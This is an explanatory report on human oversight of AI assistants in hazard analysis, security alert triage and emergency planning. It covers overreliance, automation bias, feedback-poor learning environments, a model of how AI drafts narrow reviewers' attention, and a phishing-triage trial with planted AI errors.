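# Human oversight of AI assistance in safety, security and resilience work without clear right answers

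## The work, the AI tools and the meaning of overreliance

Human oversight of AI means the arrangements that let people understand, question, correct or stop what an AI system produces or does. It is easiest to study where somebody eventually finds out the right answer, as a radiologist does when the biopsy comes back. Engineers who look for hazards in a new machine, analysts who investigate security alerts and officials who plan for floods often never find out, so they have little to learn from when they judge badly. People in all these jobs now use AI assistants to summarise evidence, rank alerts and draft assessments. Many of these assistants run on large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text to generate text themselves. Their output tends to read well whether or not it is correct.

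Decades ago, researchers studying autopilots and chemical plants were already concerned that people might accept a machine's output too readily. Their field, human factors, is the study of how people perform with tools, tasks and organisations, and most of the vocabulary for discussing the problem comes from it.

### The work and the tools

The typical task in safety engineering is hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, carried out before any harm occurs. For example, a team designing a care robot asks what happens if the arm moves when it should not, who might be standing there and how badly it could hurt them. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) describes teams that let language models draft standard hazard analysis documents, such as fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. *Traceable LLM-Generated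 Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a tool that generates candidate accident scenarios grounded in NASA's collection of aviation incident reports and supplies evidence with them, so that an analyst can review more than the prose.

Security analysts routinely judge alerts. In a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors an organisation's computer systems, an analyst decides whether a login from an unfamiliar country is an attack, a mistake or an employee on holiday. Intelligence analysts make similar judgements more slowly when they infer an adversary's intentions from partial reports. AI is already widely used to handle alerts. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, which sells such tools, in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production and 39% used it for investigations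 that run on their own. The survey also found that 55% of alerts are never investigated. Dropzone AI has a commercial interest in publishing that figure, but if it is even roughly right, the alternative to having AI assess an alert is often that nobody does.

As a result, analysts spend more of their day reviewing AI output, according to a survey of 500 security operations staff by another vendor, Swimlane (Zorz, 2026, *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*). More than nine in ten said they could catch an incorrect or incomplete recommendation, though the survey could not test this. Yet their top concern about using more AI was that analysts would lean too heavily on it.

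Emergency management, the third field, has adopted AI more slowly. Its typical task is planning, such as deciding which streets to evacuate if a river rises, in what order, and where the people will sleep. Greenberg and Anderson (2026), in *Practitioner Perspectives and the Potential of AI in Emergency Management*, drew on workshops and interviews with 49 participants, mostly from American public bodies and nonprofits. Participants most often mentioned using language models for tasks like research, compiling information, drafting incident action plans and inventing scenarios for exercises. Some did this through personal accounts. Sophisticated AI was still uncommon. More than half of local agencies in the United States have at most one full-time employee, so in many places the person who checks the AI's draft has no colleague to check it again. Jensen, Riposo and colleagues (2026), in *AI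 and the Future of Emergency Management*, counted 1,179 AI products that might be useful to the field. They say research has yet to establish whether language models can support its tasks effectively.

### Why the answer may not be clear

Four different things can stop anyone from saying what the right answer is, and more than one of them is often at work.

Facts may be missing. Before a product goes into use, nobody can verify that a hazard analysis found every way the product could fail. Siddique points out that people discover new kinds of failure only through incidents, often years after the design is final. Better information would help, if someone could get it in time.

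Experts may also disagree even when they have all the facts and none of them has made a mistake. Siddique gives the example of five experienced engineers who analyse the same system and draw five different fault trees, because each breaks the system down differently and brings different experience.

Values can also conflict. Two planners who accept the same flood forecast can disagree about how many needless evacuations a town should tolerate to avoid leaving people on one street that floods. An AI draft that recommends evacuation contains an answer to that question, usually unstated.

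Finally, the action taken may change the outcome. An analyst who locks a suspicious account never learns what the person behind it was going to do, so a prevented attack looks much like a false alarm.

Some questions in these fields have right answers that people can check, such as whether a file matches known malware or whether a shelter has the beds that a plan assigns to it. Some apparent disagreements also disappear once somebody specifies the setting, because different ratings can be correct in different settings. Siddique notes that an unexpected movement of a robot's arm is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of a person with dementia.

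In car safety, even ratings that take judgement can be checked against agreed answers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, assembled 3,000 hazard cases from industrial projects, all involving a car that delivers drive force nobody requested. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate how often a situation arises, how severe the injuries would be and how well the people involved could control the situation. A lookup table converts the three ratings into a required safety level, and anyone can check that step. The ratings themselves take judgement, but the two engineers who independently reviewed each case agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior colleague settled the rest. The result is an answer key, an agreed record of correct answers that can be used to score a person or a system.

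Nine language models, including GPT-5.5, did poorly on the benchmark. They were mostly very thorough in naming the people at risk, but none scored above 0.2 out of 1 on how well the hazardous event fitted the scenario and its chain of causes. The best score on the required safety level was 0.261, on a scale where 1 is perfect and rare levels count as much as common ones. When Wu and colleagues had the models write out their reasoning first, the models more often made the dangerous error of rating a case as needing none of the standard's safety levels when the engineers had assigned one. They did this in 41.0% of such cases, up from 14.9%. A reviewer who took the longer explanation as a sign of care would have been misled. The pattern was visible only because the benchmark has an answer key. The benchmark covers a single malfunction, so the figures may not apply to other hazards.

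### A water utility in a storm

In an invented example, a water utility has one operator on duty at 02:40 during a storm, in a control room twenty kilometres from a treatment works that has no staff at night. Over the past half hour, the pump that doses chlorine has drifted about a fifth above its usual rate. At 02:05, a maintenance contractor's account logged in to the control network from outside with the right password, though the job sheet shows no work for that night. The 02:30 reading from the chlorine sensor downstream of the pump arrived nine minutes late. An AI assistant summarises the night's events for the operator as a probable storm-related sensor fault to inspect in the morning, and leaves out the login.

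The summary may well be right. The pump adjusts its chlorine dose to the sensor reading, so a sensor that reads too low makes the pump add more. But storms also wash soil and leaves into the source water. These use up chlorine, so the pump would be correct to add more. It is also possible that someone inside the control network has changed the setting.

The operator can disconnect the control network from outside networks. This would shut out an intruder, but the operator would also lose remote control of the works, and it would take someone an hour on flooded roads to get there and turn the valves by hand.

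Competent people would disagree about this. A security analyst who has seen many stolen passwords would isolate the network at once, because an intruder who can change the chlorine dose can change other things too. A process engineer would object that the dose is still far from harmful, that readings come in late in every storm, and that losing control of the works in bad weather is the more likely way to leave a town without water. A third person might disable only the contractor's account and call the contractor, which takes ten minutes and helps only if the intruder has no other way in.

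All four sources of doubt are present. Nobody in the room knows who was behind the login. The analyst and the engineer weigh the same facts differently. Whether a small chance of tampered water is worse than a larger chance of dry taps depends on what the town cares about. If the operator isolates the network and the night passes quietly, the operator may later learn from the logs whether there was an intruder, but not what the intruder would have done next.

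### Overreliance and its neighbours

*Overreliance* is accepting an AI output when the available evidence, or a check worth making, would have shown it to be wrong or unsupported. If the operator reads "probable sensor fault" and turns back to the weather radar without opening the access log, which is one click away, that is overreliance, because the operator would have seen from the log that the summary rests on only part of the night's events. It is still overreliance if the sensor turns out to be broken. Because the definition depends on the evidence and on the effort and risk of checking, it can be used even where the truth never comes out. An operator who declines to send a technician through a flood for every late reading is not overrelying, because that check is not worth the risk.

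*Automation bias* is a person's tendency to let an automated output replace their own search for and weighing of evidence. An operator would show it by working through the sensor trends and the access log on nights without a summary, but reading only the summary on other nights. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article on what AI designers can learn from aviation, links the term to analyses of accidents in which pilots either blindly accepted the autopilot's output or failed to act unless it alerted them.

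A person makes an *omission error* when they fail to notice or act on a problem because the system did not flag it. The operator who never learns of the login makes this error if the login was an intruder's. Reviewing a summary line by line does not prevent it, since every line may be accurate even when the summary leaves out the problem. Siddique estimates that engineers who review an AI's hazard analysis spend 60 to 70% of their effort verifying what it contains and the rest looking for what it lacks. The split is a guess rather than a measurement, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because searching for gaps, unlike checking a list, has no end.

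A *commission error* is following a wrong system output despite contrary evidence. Suppose an intruder really has raised the dose, and a second, independent sensor at the outlet of the works also shows chlorine rising. The operator sees both readings but still accepts the system's output of "sensor fault" and silences the alarm.

People also make the opposite mistake, known as *algorithm aversion*, when they reject a system's output in favour of their own judgement even though the system is more reliable. For example, the assistant might have distinguished broken sensors from real trouble more accurately than the night staff over two years. But the operator, annoyed by one bad summary last month, now ignores them all and isolates the network on a hunch, cutting off the works because of a faulty sensor.

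*Appropriate reliance* means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An operator who dismissed every summary would never overrely on one, but would fail this standard by rejecting correct summaries. The term describes a pattern over many nights, in which the operator accepts "sensor fault" when the sensor has failed and rejects it when somebody has changed the dose. Measuring appropriate reliance therefore requires knowing what actually happened each night, whereas overreliance can often be judged from what was on the screen at the time.

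### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why a capable operator would slip into any of this. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about process plants and flight decks. She describes a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which are likely to be the hard ones, and must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

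Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. People develop knowledge of how a plant behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and they recall it more easily the more often they need it. An operator also needs a current picture of the plant. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone summoned by an alarm does not have that time. Constant monitoring is also difficult, because even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for much longer than half an hour. Making them keep a log does not solve this, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are", and they can tick a box marked "reviewed" just as inattentively.

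Bainbridge argues that when a computer is used because it decides better than the operator, the operator lacks a clear standard for checking its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She calls this monitoring task impossible. Her paper is an argument based on studies of industrial operators, and language models differ from the controllers she had in mind. A plant controller follows rules that an engineer wrote, and its errors tend to show up in the plant, whereas a poor summary may have no visible effect.

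The part about practice carries over most directly. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. In the Swimlane survey, about a quarter of security staff said that AI had held back their ability to build skills. They were about as content with their jobs (91%) as colleagues who said it had helped them learn (92%), so a manager who asks only about morale will miss the problem. Reading evidence critically is a cognitive skill, and *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) cites earlier research which found that cognitive and accuracy-based skills decay faster with disuse than physical ones.

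### Approving, monitoring and sampling

How much of this applies to a person depends on the job the organisation has given them. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 seminar in Germany, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues distinguish a person who approves AI output before it takes effect ("in the loop") from one who monitors the system and can intervene ("on the loop"). They add that a check can cover every output or only selected samples. They say that effective overseers need, among other things, access to the relevant facts and the power to change what happens. The water operator has that power but too few of the facts, because the summary left out the login. The European Union's AI Act writes a version of human oversight into law.

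As an approver, the operator would have to accept "sensor fault" before the alarm closed. This requires a human decision on each output, though by the fortieth alarm of a stormy night the operator may accept the output without really considering it. As a monitor, the operator would watch a running list while the assistant closed minor alarms, and could reopen any of them. This saves a great deal of work but has the attention problem Bainbridge described.

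A supervisor who reviews samples might compare thirty of last month's summaries with the full logs. This comes too late to help anyone at 02:40, but it is the most likely way to discover that the summaries regularly leave out logins, which an operator who sees one night at a time would struggle to notice. Sampling is less reliable for finding rare faults. If one summary in 200 omits something important, a random sample of thirty has only about a 14% chance of including at least one such summary.

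## Why overreliance costs more when outcomes stay uncertain

Overreliance does more harm when outcomes stay uncertain because people keep accepting wrong AI outputs for longer before they notice. A radiologist grows wary after a few biopsies show that the AI was wrong, but a safety engineer may get no such warning for years. The total harm is roughly the harm from each error, multiplied by the number of errors a month and the number of months before somebody notices. The total can therefore be higher in safety engineering even if each error does no more harm than one in radiology.

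Most of the theory behind this argument is older than language models, so it matters which steps carry over.

### Questions with no true answer

*Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1973) divides problems into tame and wicked ones. A tame problem, such as an equation or a chess puzzle, has a clear statement and a test of whether someone has solved it, whereas a wicked problem has neither. People who disagree about what the problem is will disagree about what would solve it, and a solution can be better or worse but not true or false. Writing about social policy, Rittel and Webber argued that a society with many competing values has no undisputed public good against which to judge a policy.

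In flood planning, for example, an AI assistant might draft an evacuation plan that empties the riverside streets first and leaves a care home until the buses return. No later event can prove the plan wrong. If the water stops short of the care home, the planners may have been lucky, and if it reaches the home, a different order might have stranded someone else. A reviewer can still find the plan poor, perhaps because the residents need two hours to board a bus. But the reviewer has to work that out by thinking about the town, since there is no correct plan to compare it with.

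Many uncertain questions are not wicked in this sense. An intruder either did or didn't use the contractor's password at the water utility, and the operator doesn't know which. The difficulty with such questions lies in what people can learn from experience.

### What experience teaches

*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells the story of an early twentieth-century New York physician who was famous for spotting typhoid before anyone else could, by feeling patients' tongues. His predictions kept coming true because he was carrying the infection from one patient to the next on his hands.

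Hogarth and his co-authors call a learning environment kind when feedback is plentiful and accurate, and wicked when it is poor, misleading or missing. Rittel and Webber use "wicked" in a different sense, because a question with a definite answer can still arise in a wicked learning environment. Hogarth and his co-authors compare the setting where people learn a lesson with the setting where they apply it. Random differences between the two only add noise, but when the differences are systematic, people learn the wrong lesson and more experience may not help.

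One of their examples is a personnel manager who hires only people with high test scores and so never sees how the others would have performed. Similarly, security analysts who investigate the alerts an AI flags and close the ones it dismisses learn a lot about its false alarms but very little about the attacks it misses. Like the physician, an analyst who locks every account the AI calls compromised may count each week without an attack as a success for the AI.

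A lack of feedback can also prolong algorithm aversion. Hogarth and colleagues describe managers who abandon a new process after one bad result, so they never learn that it usually works.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had spent much of his studying fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment with stable patterns to learn and prolonged practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Burning buildings and sick infants give fairly reliable warning signs, but long-term world politics does not.

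Feeling sure of a judgment does little to make up for the lack of these conditions. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he could tell how each would do. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

Kahneman and Klein cite a review of occupations in which test pilots and livestock judges showed real expertise and intelligence analysts performed poorly. They add that most professionals are skilled at only some of their tasks. An intelligence analyst may get good feedback on short-term questions and almost none on long-term ones, but feel equally confident about both. A security analyst might likewise be very good at recognising phishing emails, which colleagues confirm the same day, but much worse at spotting the start of a slow intrusion.

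Checking an AI's work is also a skill, and the same two conditions apply to it. Reviewers learn to spot bad summaries only if they find out which summaries were bad and the assistant keeps making similar mistakes. When a vendor replaces the underlying model, the kinds of mistakes it makes may suddenly change.

### Ten outcomes out of two hundred

A team can learn little about its error rate from a few outcomes. Suppose it makes 200 AI-assisted assessments a year and later learns whether 10 of them were right. If 5% of all its assessments are wrong, the chance that it sees no errors among those 10 is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If 15% are wrong, the chance is still 0.85^10, or about 20%, so the team would see no errors in about one year in five.

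If the team learned all 200 outcomes, it would expect 10 errors at the lower rate and 30 at the higher. It could then tell the two rates apart by treating 19 or more errors as a sign of the higher one, and would be wrong less than one year in a hundred.

A manager who thought both rates equally likely at the start of the year should, after a clean record, still put the chance that the true rate is 15% at one in four. At that rate, about 28 of the 190 assessments that nobody followed up would be wrong. Even an error rate of 26% would produce a clean record one year in twenty.

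The calculation assumes that every assessment has the same chance of being wrong, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the ten known cases are typical of all 200. These assumptions often don't hold in real work, usually in ways that make a clean record less informative. Suppose half the cases involve remote logins, and the assistant gets 30% of those wrong and none of the others. The overall error rate is still 15%. But if the ten known cases all come from the same half, and either half is equally likely, the chance of a clean record rises from 20% to 51%.

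Waiting for more outcomes helps only slowly. The team would need to see 19 correct outcomes in a row, which would take about two years, before the chance of a model with a 15% error rate doing as well fell below one in twenty. The vendor may well have replaced the model by then.

### Trust without a track record

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), describe trust as the attitude that something or someone will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People tend to rely on automation they trust, so designers should want that trust to match what the automation can do, a match Lee and See call *calibration*. They also consider the *resolution* of trust, which is how much it changes when the system's ability changes, and its *specificity*, which is how closely it is tied to a particular function and moment. A general feeling that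 "the summaries are good" is too coarse, because the water operator might reasonably trust the assistant to describe a trend in the chlorine readings, trust it less to notice an odd login, and less still during a storm, when several things go wrong together.

Lee and See say that people base trust in a system on its performance, the process by which it works and its designers' purpose. Without outcomes, people lack most of the information about performance. Process is also hard to judge, because even an engineer cannot read through a language model's rules as they could a plant controller's. People then fall back on other cues, including whether the system agrees with them.

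An experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied advisers' accuracy independently of how often they agreed with the participant. Without feedback, participants' reported trust followed agreement rather than accuracy, although accuracy did have some effect on how far the advice shifted their confidence.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people learned to tell good language models from bad ones when they saw the right answer after each conversation. They followed the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without the answers, the consistently wrong assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the consistently right one 38%, so people did not learn from conversation alone which assistant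 to trust. However, each participant discussed only five puzzles, and an analyst who can open the logs has more evidence than they did.

### What a fluent draft hides

Reviewers of human work use visible flaws to decide what to check more closely. A colleague who ran out of time leaves a thin section, an inconsistent label or an awkward sentence. A language model can write its guesses in the same even prose as the well-supported parts. Reviewers may also know less about the case than they used to. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) describes how people have moved from producing work to evaluating it, often with little of the context they would have gained by doing it themselves.

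Leaving out contrary evidence makes a summary worse but also more convincing. Kahneman and Klein point out that people's confidence often depends on how consistent the information is, whatever its quality, so flimsy, repetitive evidence can make them far too sure. They were discussing people's own judgements, but the point plausibly extends to summaries that people read. At the water utility, "storm-related sensor fault" accounts neatly for the rising dose, the late reading and the weather, partly because the assistant left out the login, the one fact that does not fit.

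The first explanation a person sees also affects which others come to mind. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this by asking whether German cars cost more or less than $100,000 on average. People who hear that question think of Mercedes and BMWs, while those who hear $30,000 instead think of Volkswagens. The two groups' estimates of the average price can then differ by as much as $35,000, and they confidently deny that the first question affected them. Similarly, an operator who reads "sensor fault" will start thinking of dirty probes and loose cables. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, calls this hypothesis narrowing and warns that reviewers may stop exploring weak signals that the AI did not emphasise.

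A colleague who approached the problem differently might catch the operator's mistake, unless the colleague uses the same assistant. Suppose three teams each have a one-in-twenty chance of missing a certain hazard. If their errors are independent, all three will miss it in one case out of 8,000. If they all accept the output of one model that misses it as often as each team would, that rises to one in twenty. Human teams are never fully independent, because they read the same textbooks and standards, but a shared model adds another common source of error.

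People may even take the shared error as confirmation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with an AI that drew on more than one kind of input. Participants followed its advice more often when the inputs pointed to the same answer, even though the AI was right 75% of the time either way. Similarly, three water utilities that all receive "sensor fault" from the same model could easily reassure one another. Stein adds that an organisation can miss a common error of this kind if it reviews the AI's conclusions only one at a time.

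### A model of the competence shadow

Siddique combines several of these effects in a mathematical model of hazard analysis. He uses the term *competence shadow* for the way an AI's draft narrows what a human reviewer considers. In his example, the AI's list of hazards for a care robot covers mechanical failures and collisions but not how people with dementia behave around the robot. The reviewer works through the list and never considers dementia.

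The model measures quality as the share of all real safety issues that the final analysis contains. Siddique supposes that an engineer working alone finds 85% of them and the AI alone finds 65%. When an engineer reviews the AI's draft, the result is:

quality = 0.65 + 0.35 × r × 0.85

Here 0.35 is the share of issues the AI missed, and r is the fraction of the engineer's normal ability to find them that remains under the shadow. Siddique calculates r by multiplying four numbers. The AI's framing leaves 80% of the possible failures easy to think of. Only 30% of the review effort goes into looking for gaps. Engineers keep only 70% of the issues that they found and the AI didn't, because they doubt themselves when the AI hasn't flagged an issue. Managers who have seen the AI finish a draft in minutes cut the time for analysis to 60%. The product is about 0.10, which means the engineer and the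 AI together find 68% of the issues, fewer than the engineer would have found alone. If the draft had no effect on the engineer, they would have found 95%.

These numbers are illustrative, and Siddique says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Even so, the estimate of how much ability the engineer keeps could be well off without changing the conclusion. With an AI that finds 65% of the issues, reviewing its draft beats working alone only if the engineer keeps at least 67% of their normal ability to find what it missed, and the example assumes they keep 10%.

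The biggest loss comes from the assumption that 30% of the effort finds only 30% of the gaps. That is probably too pessimistic, since the first hour of a search usually finds more than the last. But even if 30% of the effort found 60% of the gaps, quality would rise only to 71%. If r is near 0.10, the AI alone would have to find 84% of the issues for an engineer reviewing its draft to do as well as one working unaided. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, but his formula yields 84% with the values he states.

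He compares reviewing an AI's draft with three other ways of working. His headline figures do not all use the same number of analysts or the same time pressure, so the last column recalculates them for one analyst with no cut in time.

| Way of working | What happens | Siddique's figure | One analyst, no time cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an AI draft | The AI analyses first and a person checks the result | 68% | 70% |
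| Independent analysis | People and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results | 88% | 84% |
| AI for clerical tasks | People do the analysis, and the AI formats it and cross-references standards | 84% | 84% |
| Human draft first | A person analyses alone, then the AI looks for gaps | 90% | 90% |

Reviewing an AI draft comes last in both columns. The order of the other three is much less certain. Siddique's formula for independent analysis subtracts 12 percentage points for issues that both people and AI overlook, but he makes no such deduction elsewhere. Without it, one analyst and an AI working separately would find 95% of issues. The 90% figure for a human draft also assumes that managers don't shorten the schedule. If they cut the analyst's time by 15%, the figure falls to 81%, below the 85% for an engineer with enough time and no AI.

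The model assumes that every item on the AI's list is a real hazard and that reviewers keep them all, so it doesn't account for the effort of sorting through false entries or the benefit of a reviewer who removes them. It is best read as an argument about when a team sees the AI's draft. A team that sees it first may miss hazards it would otherwise have found, and the finished document will not show which ones.

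### Does having more time help?

Most research on automation bias has involved people in a hurry, such as pilots and clinicians. A nuclear regulator may spend months on one technical review, which ought to make careless acceptance less likely. Stein, of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, agrees that slow review has advantages. Reviewers have time to think, several layers of staff look at the same submission, and each has to justify conclusions in writing.

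Stein argues that slow work also brings risks. Over months and years, reviewers get used to an assistant that is nearly always right and begin to treat the lack of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. Submissions are so long and technical that it is very tempting to hand the completeness check to the AI. Reviewers' skills can fade, and with several layers of review, each person may assume that somebody else has checked the AI's work. Stein cites an experiment in which teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. Written justification protects quality only if reviewers do the reasoning themselves, and an AI can now also draft the justification.

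If 5% of an assistant's conclusions are wrong, a perfectly careful reviewer who checks ten of them will find no errors 60% of the time. Careful checking therefore usually brings no visible reward, which helps explain why people get used to a good assistant. An institution would soon abandon an assistant that was plainly bad, so Stein worries most about those reliable enough for people to trust.

Stein says direct evidence is limited because nuclear regulators have hardly begun to use AI in this way. He extrapolates from aviation, medicine and air defence. The mechanisms are plausible, but nobody yet knows how quickly they develop in a regulator's office or whether the extra layers of review outweigh them.

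*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, 2026) raises a broader doubt about extrapolating from older automation. It uses a standard model that divides mental work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do and specifying the action. Generative AI can do all four at once. At the water utility, one assistant could collect the logs, diagnose a sensor fault, decide that the repair can wait until morning and write the work order. The operator would not need to do any of the steps that might have led them to the login.

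Researchers established the classic effects of automation by studying trained operators in bounded domains. In the "lumberjack effect", for example, more automation improves routine performance but makes people perform worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that bigger trees fall harder. Pak and colleagues consider it an open question whether such effects persist, grow or change when untrained people use AI for almost anything.

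The older research probably applies better to some people in these fields than to others. A security analyst is a trained operator with a fairly well-defined job, even if they have never studied how the assistant fails. An emergency manager who drafts an evacuation plan with a personal chatbot account is much closer to the users Pak and colleagues have in mind.

### The case for relying on AI more

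A serious objection to all of this is that simple statistical formulas often predict outcomes at least as well as experts do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared such formulas with experts' predictions, mostly those of clinical psychologists. As Kahneman and Klein recount, the formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the experts had. A later analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, found that mechanical prediction was better in 63, about equal in 65 and worse in 8.

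Much of the formulas' advantage came from consistency. A person who sees the same case twice may judge it differently, while a formula gives the same answer every time. One researcher asked 29 clinicians to diagnose patients from personality tests and then built a statistical model of each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated.

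The objection is strongest where feedback on outcomes is scarce, because the lack of feedback that hides an AI's errors also prevents experts from becoming skilled. If an intelligence analyst has never learned which long-term judgements were right, their instinct to overrule the AI may be worth very little. An analyst who rejects the output of a system with a better record is showing algorithm aversion rather than avoiding overreliance.

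But researchers in Meehl's tradition could show that the formulas were better than expert judgement only because they knew the outcomes, such as whether the student passed or the patient relapsed. Kahneman and Klein say that replacing judgement with an algorithm requires, among other things, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases and conditions that are unlikely to change. Loan decisions meet these requirements fairly well. Hazard analysis of a new kind of robot lacks the first two, and security work lacks the third because attackers deliberately change their methods. Even where an algorithm replaces judgement, Kahneman and Klein want people to keep monitoring its performance and watching for changes in its environment.

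A language model may also lack the consistency that Meehl's successors found to be the main advantage of simple formulas, since its answers can change when someone rewords the same facts. A team can test this without knowing any outcomes by submitting the same case several times in different words, though a model that passes may still be consistently wrong.

Defenders of human review also need to show that reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, because reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose 5% of an assistant's outputs are wrong and a reviewer corrects half of those. The reviewer then improves overall accuracy only if they wrongly overturn fewer than 2.6% of the correct outputs. If 15% of the outputs are wrong and the reviewer still corrects half, the limit is 8.8%. The limit also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If an uncorrected error does ten times as much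 harm as a needless reversal, the 2.6% limit rises to 26%.

The right amount of reliance depends on how often the assistant is wrong, how many of its errors reviewers catch and how many good outputs they reject. A team that learns the outcomes of only ten cases a year cannot estimate any of these well from its own records. Better estimates require giving reviewers cases whose answers are already known.

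## Experiments in which the right answer was known

Researchers can measure overreliance directly by giving people cases with known answers and planting AI errors among them. They compare how often people accept each error with how often they make the same mistake without AI. The experiment closest to daily work in a security operations centre is a Microsoft trial of an AI agent that sorts suspicious emails.

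### A trial with planted errors

Employees of a large company may report hundreds or thousands of suspicious emails a week, most of them harmless. Microsoft's AI agent labels each one "malicious" or "not malicious" and writes a short explanation. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), by a Microsoft employee, tested the agent with 167 professional security analysts from outside the company.

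Bono started with 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders and security researchers judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless. The agent classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors for the analysts to catch. For ten malicious emails, he changed the agent's verdict to "not malicious" and replaced its explanation with one from a harmless email. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also created five false "malicious" verdicts, and made sure that no explanation obviously contradicted its email.

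Each analyst judged 25 emails, including one that the agent had wrongly called malicious and one that it had wrongly called not malicious, and could open a folder with each email's text, screenshots and links. The 52 analysts in the control group saw the emails in random order and heard nothing about AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdicts and explanations, with the emails it called malicious first. Bono told them that about 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which were the exact rates in their queue. A "blind" group of 59 saw the emails in the same order but didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

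The table shows how often the control and aware groups made mistakes on each kind of email.

| Agent's verdict | Correct answer | Mistake | Control group | Aware group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | Missing the attack | 18% | 12% |
| Malicious | Harmless | Raising a false alarm | 48% | 54% |
| Not malicious | Harmless | Raising a false alarm | 35% | 14% |
| Not malicious | Malicious | Missing the attack | 17% | 46% |

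The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, but those in the last two almost certainly aren't. Analysts who saw a "not malicious" label raised far fewer false alarms, but about 26 of the 56 let a real attack through, compared with 9 of 52 in the control group.

This is a clear case of overreliance. Most of the control group found the attack using the same folder, so the folder held enough evidence to find it. The aware analysts were professionals who knew the agent's error rate, and their pay depended partly on accuracy.

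Bono has weaker evidence for his claim that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, which he stresses. He used only five false "malicious" verdicts, all on emails that nearly half of the control group got wrong anyway, and his results are still consistent with a rise of 20 percentage points in false alarms. He also stresses that analysts spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the control group did, but the aware group saw those emails first, while they were getting used to the task, which may explain some of the extra time.

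The order of the emails also complicates the main result. The false "not malicious" verdict always came in a long run of harmless emails, where an analyst might have relaxed even without a label. The blind group's mistakes would show how much the order mattered, because that group saw the same order without labels, but Bono's breakdown of mistakes omits them.

### What a missed attack would have to cost

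Whether it made sense to rely on the label depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. The agent marked 20 of each analyst's 25 emails as harmless, and 19 of them were. On those 19, the aware group's rate of false alarms was 21 percentage points lower, or about 4 fewer false alarms per analyst (19 × 0.21). On the other email, which was malicious, seeing the label added 0.29 missed attacks per analyst. Dividing 4 by 0.29 gives about 14, so relying on the label does more harm than good if a missed attack is more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm.

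In the trial, analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email, so missing an attack lost them only four points. Because on average the label gained them about 4 points and lost them 1.2, and their bonus also depended on speed, analysts who wanted the money had good reason to rely on the agent.

Errors have different consequences for a real security team. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes of someone's time, relying on the label is no longer worthwhile once the average missed attack takes up more than about two hours and twenty minutes. Many phishing emails come to nothing, but a single stolen password can take weeks to deal with, so many security managers would put the ratio of time lost to a missed attack over time lost to a false alarm well above 14.

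The figure is rough. With groups of this size, the true increase in missed attacks could plausibly be from 12 to 46 percentage points, which puts the break-even point between about 9 and 32 false alarms. The break-even point also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If 1% of its "not malicious" verdicts were wrong instead of 5%, and analysts behaved the same way, it would rise to about 72. But people may check less carefully when errors are rarer, as Stein warned about reviewers at nuclear regulators. If the label then added twice as many misses per malicious email, the break-even point would be about 36.

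### Leaving harmless verdicts unreviewed

Bono concludes that analysts should not review "not malicious" verdicts, because they mostly agree with those verdicts. According to Microsoft, the product already closes the alerts it judges to be false alarms and leaves only the ones it judges malicious open for an analyst. Microsoft says that in most organisations, more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms.

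Bono calculated that analysts who reviewed only the emails the agent called malicious would find 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the control group. That figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes and about 12% of the emails are malicious. It falls to 3.1 if 20% of the emails are malicious, the agent catches 80% of those, and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts are right. In both cases, about five-sixths of the gain comes from skipping the emails marked harmless, and the rest comes from the agent's verdicts and explanations.

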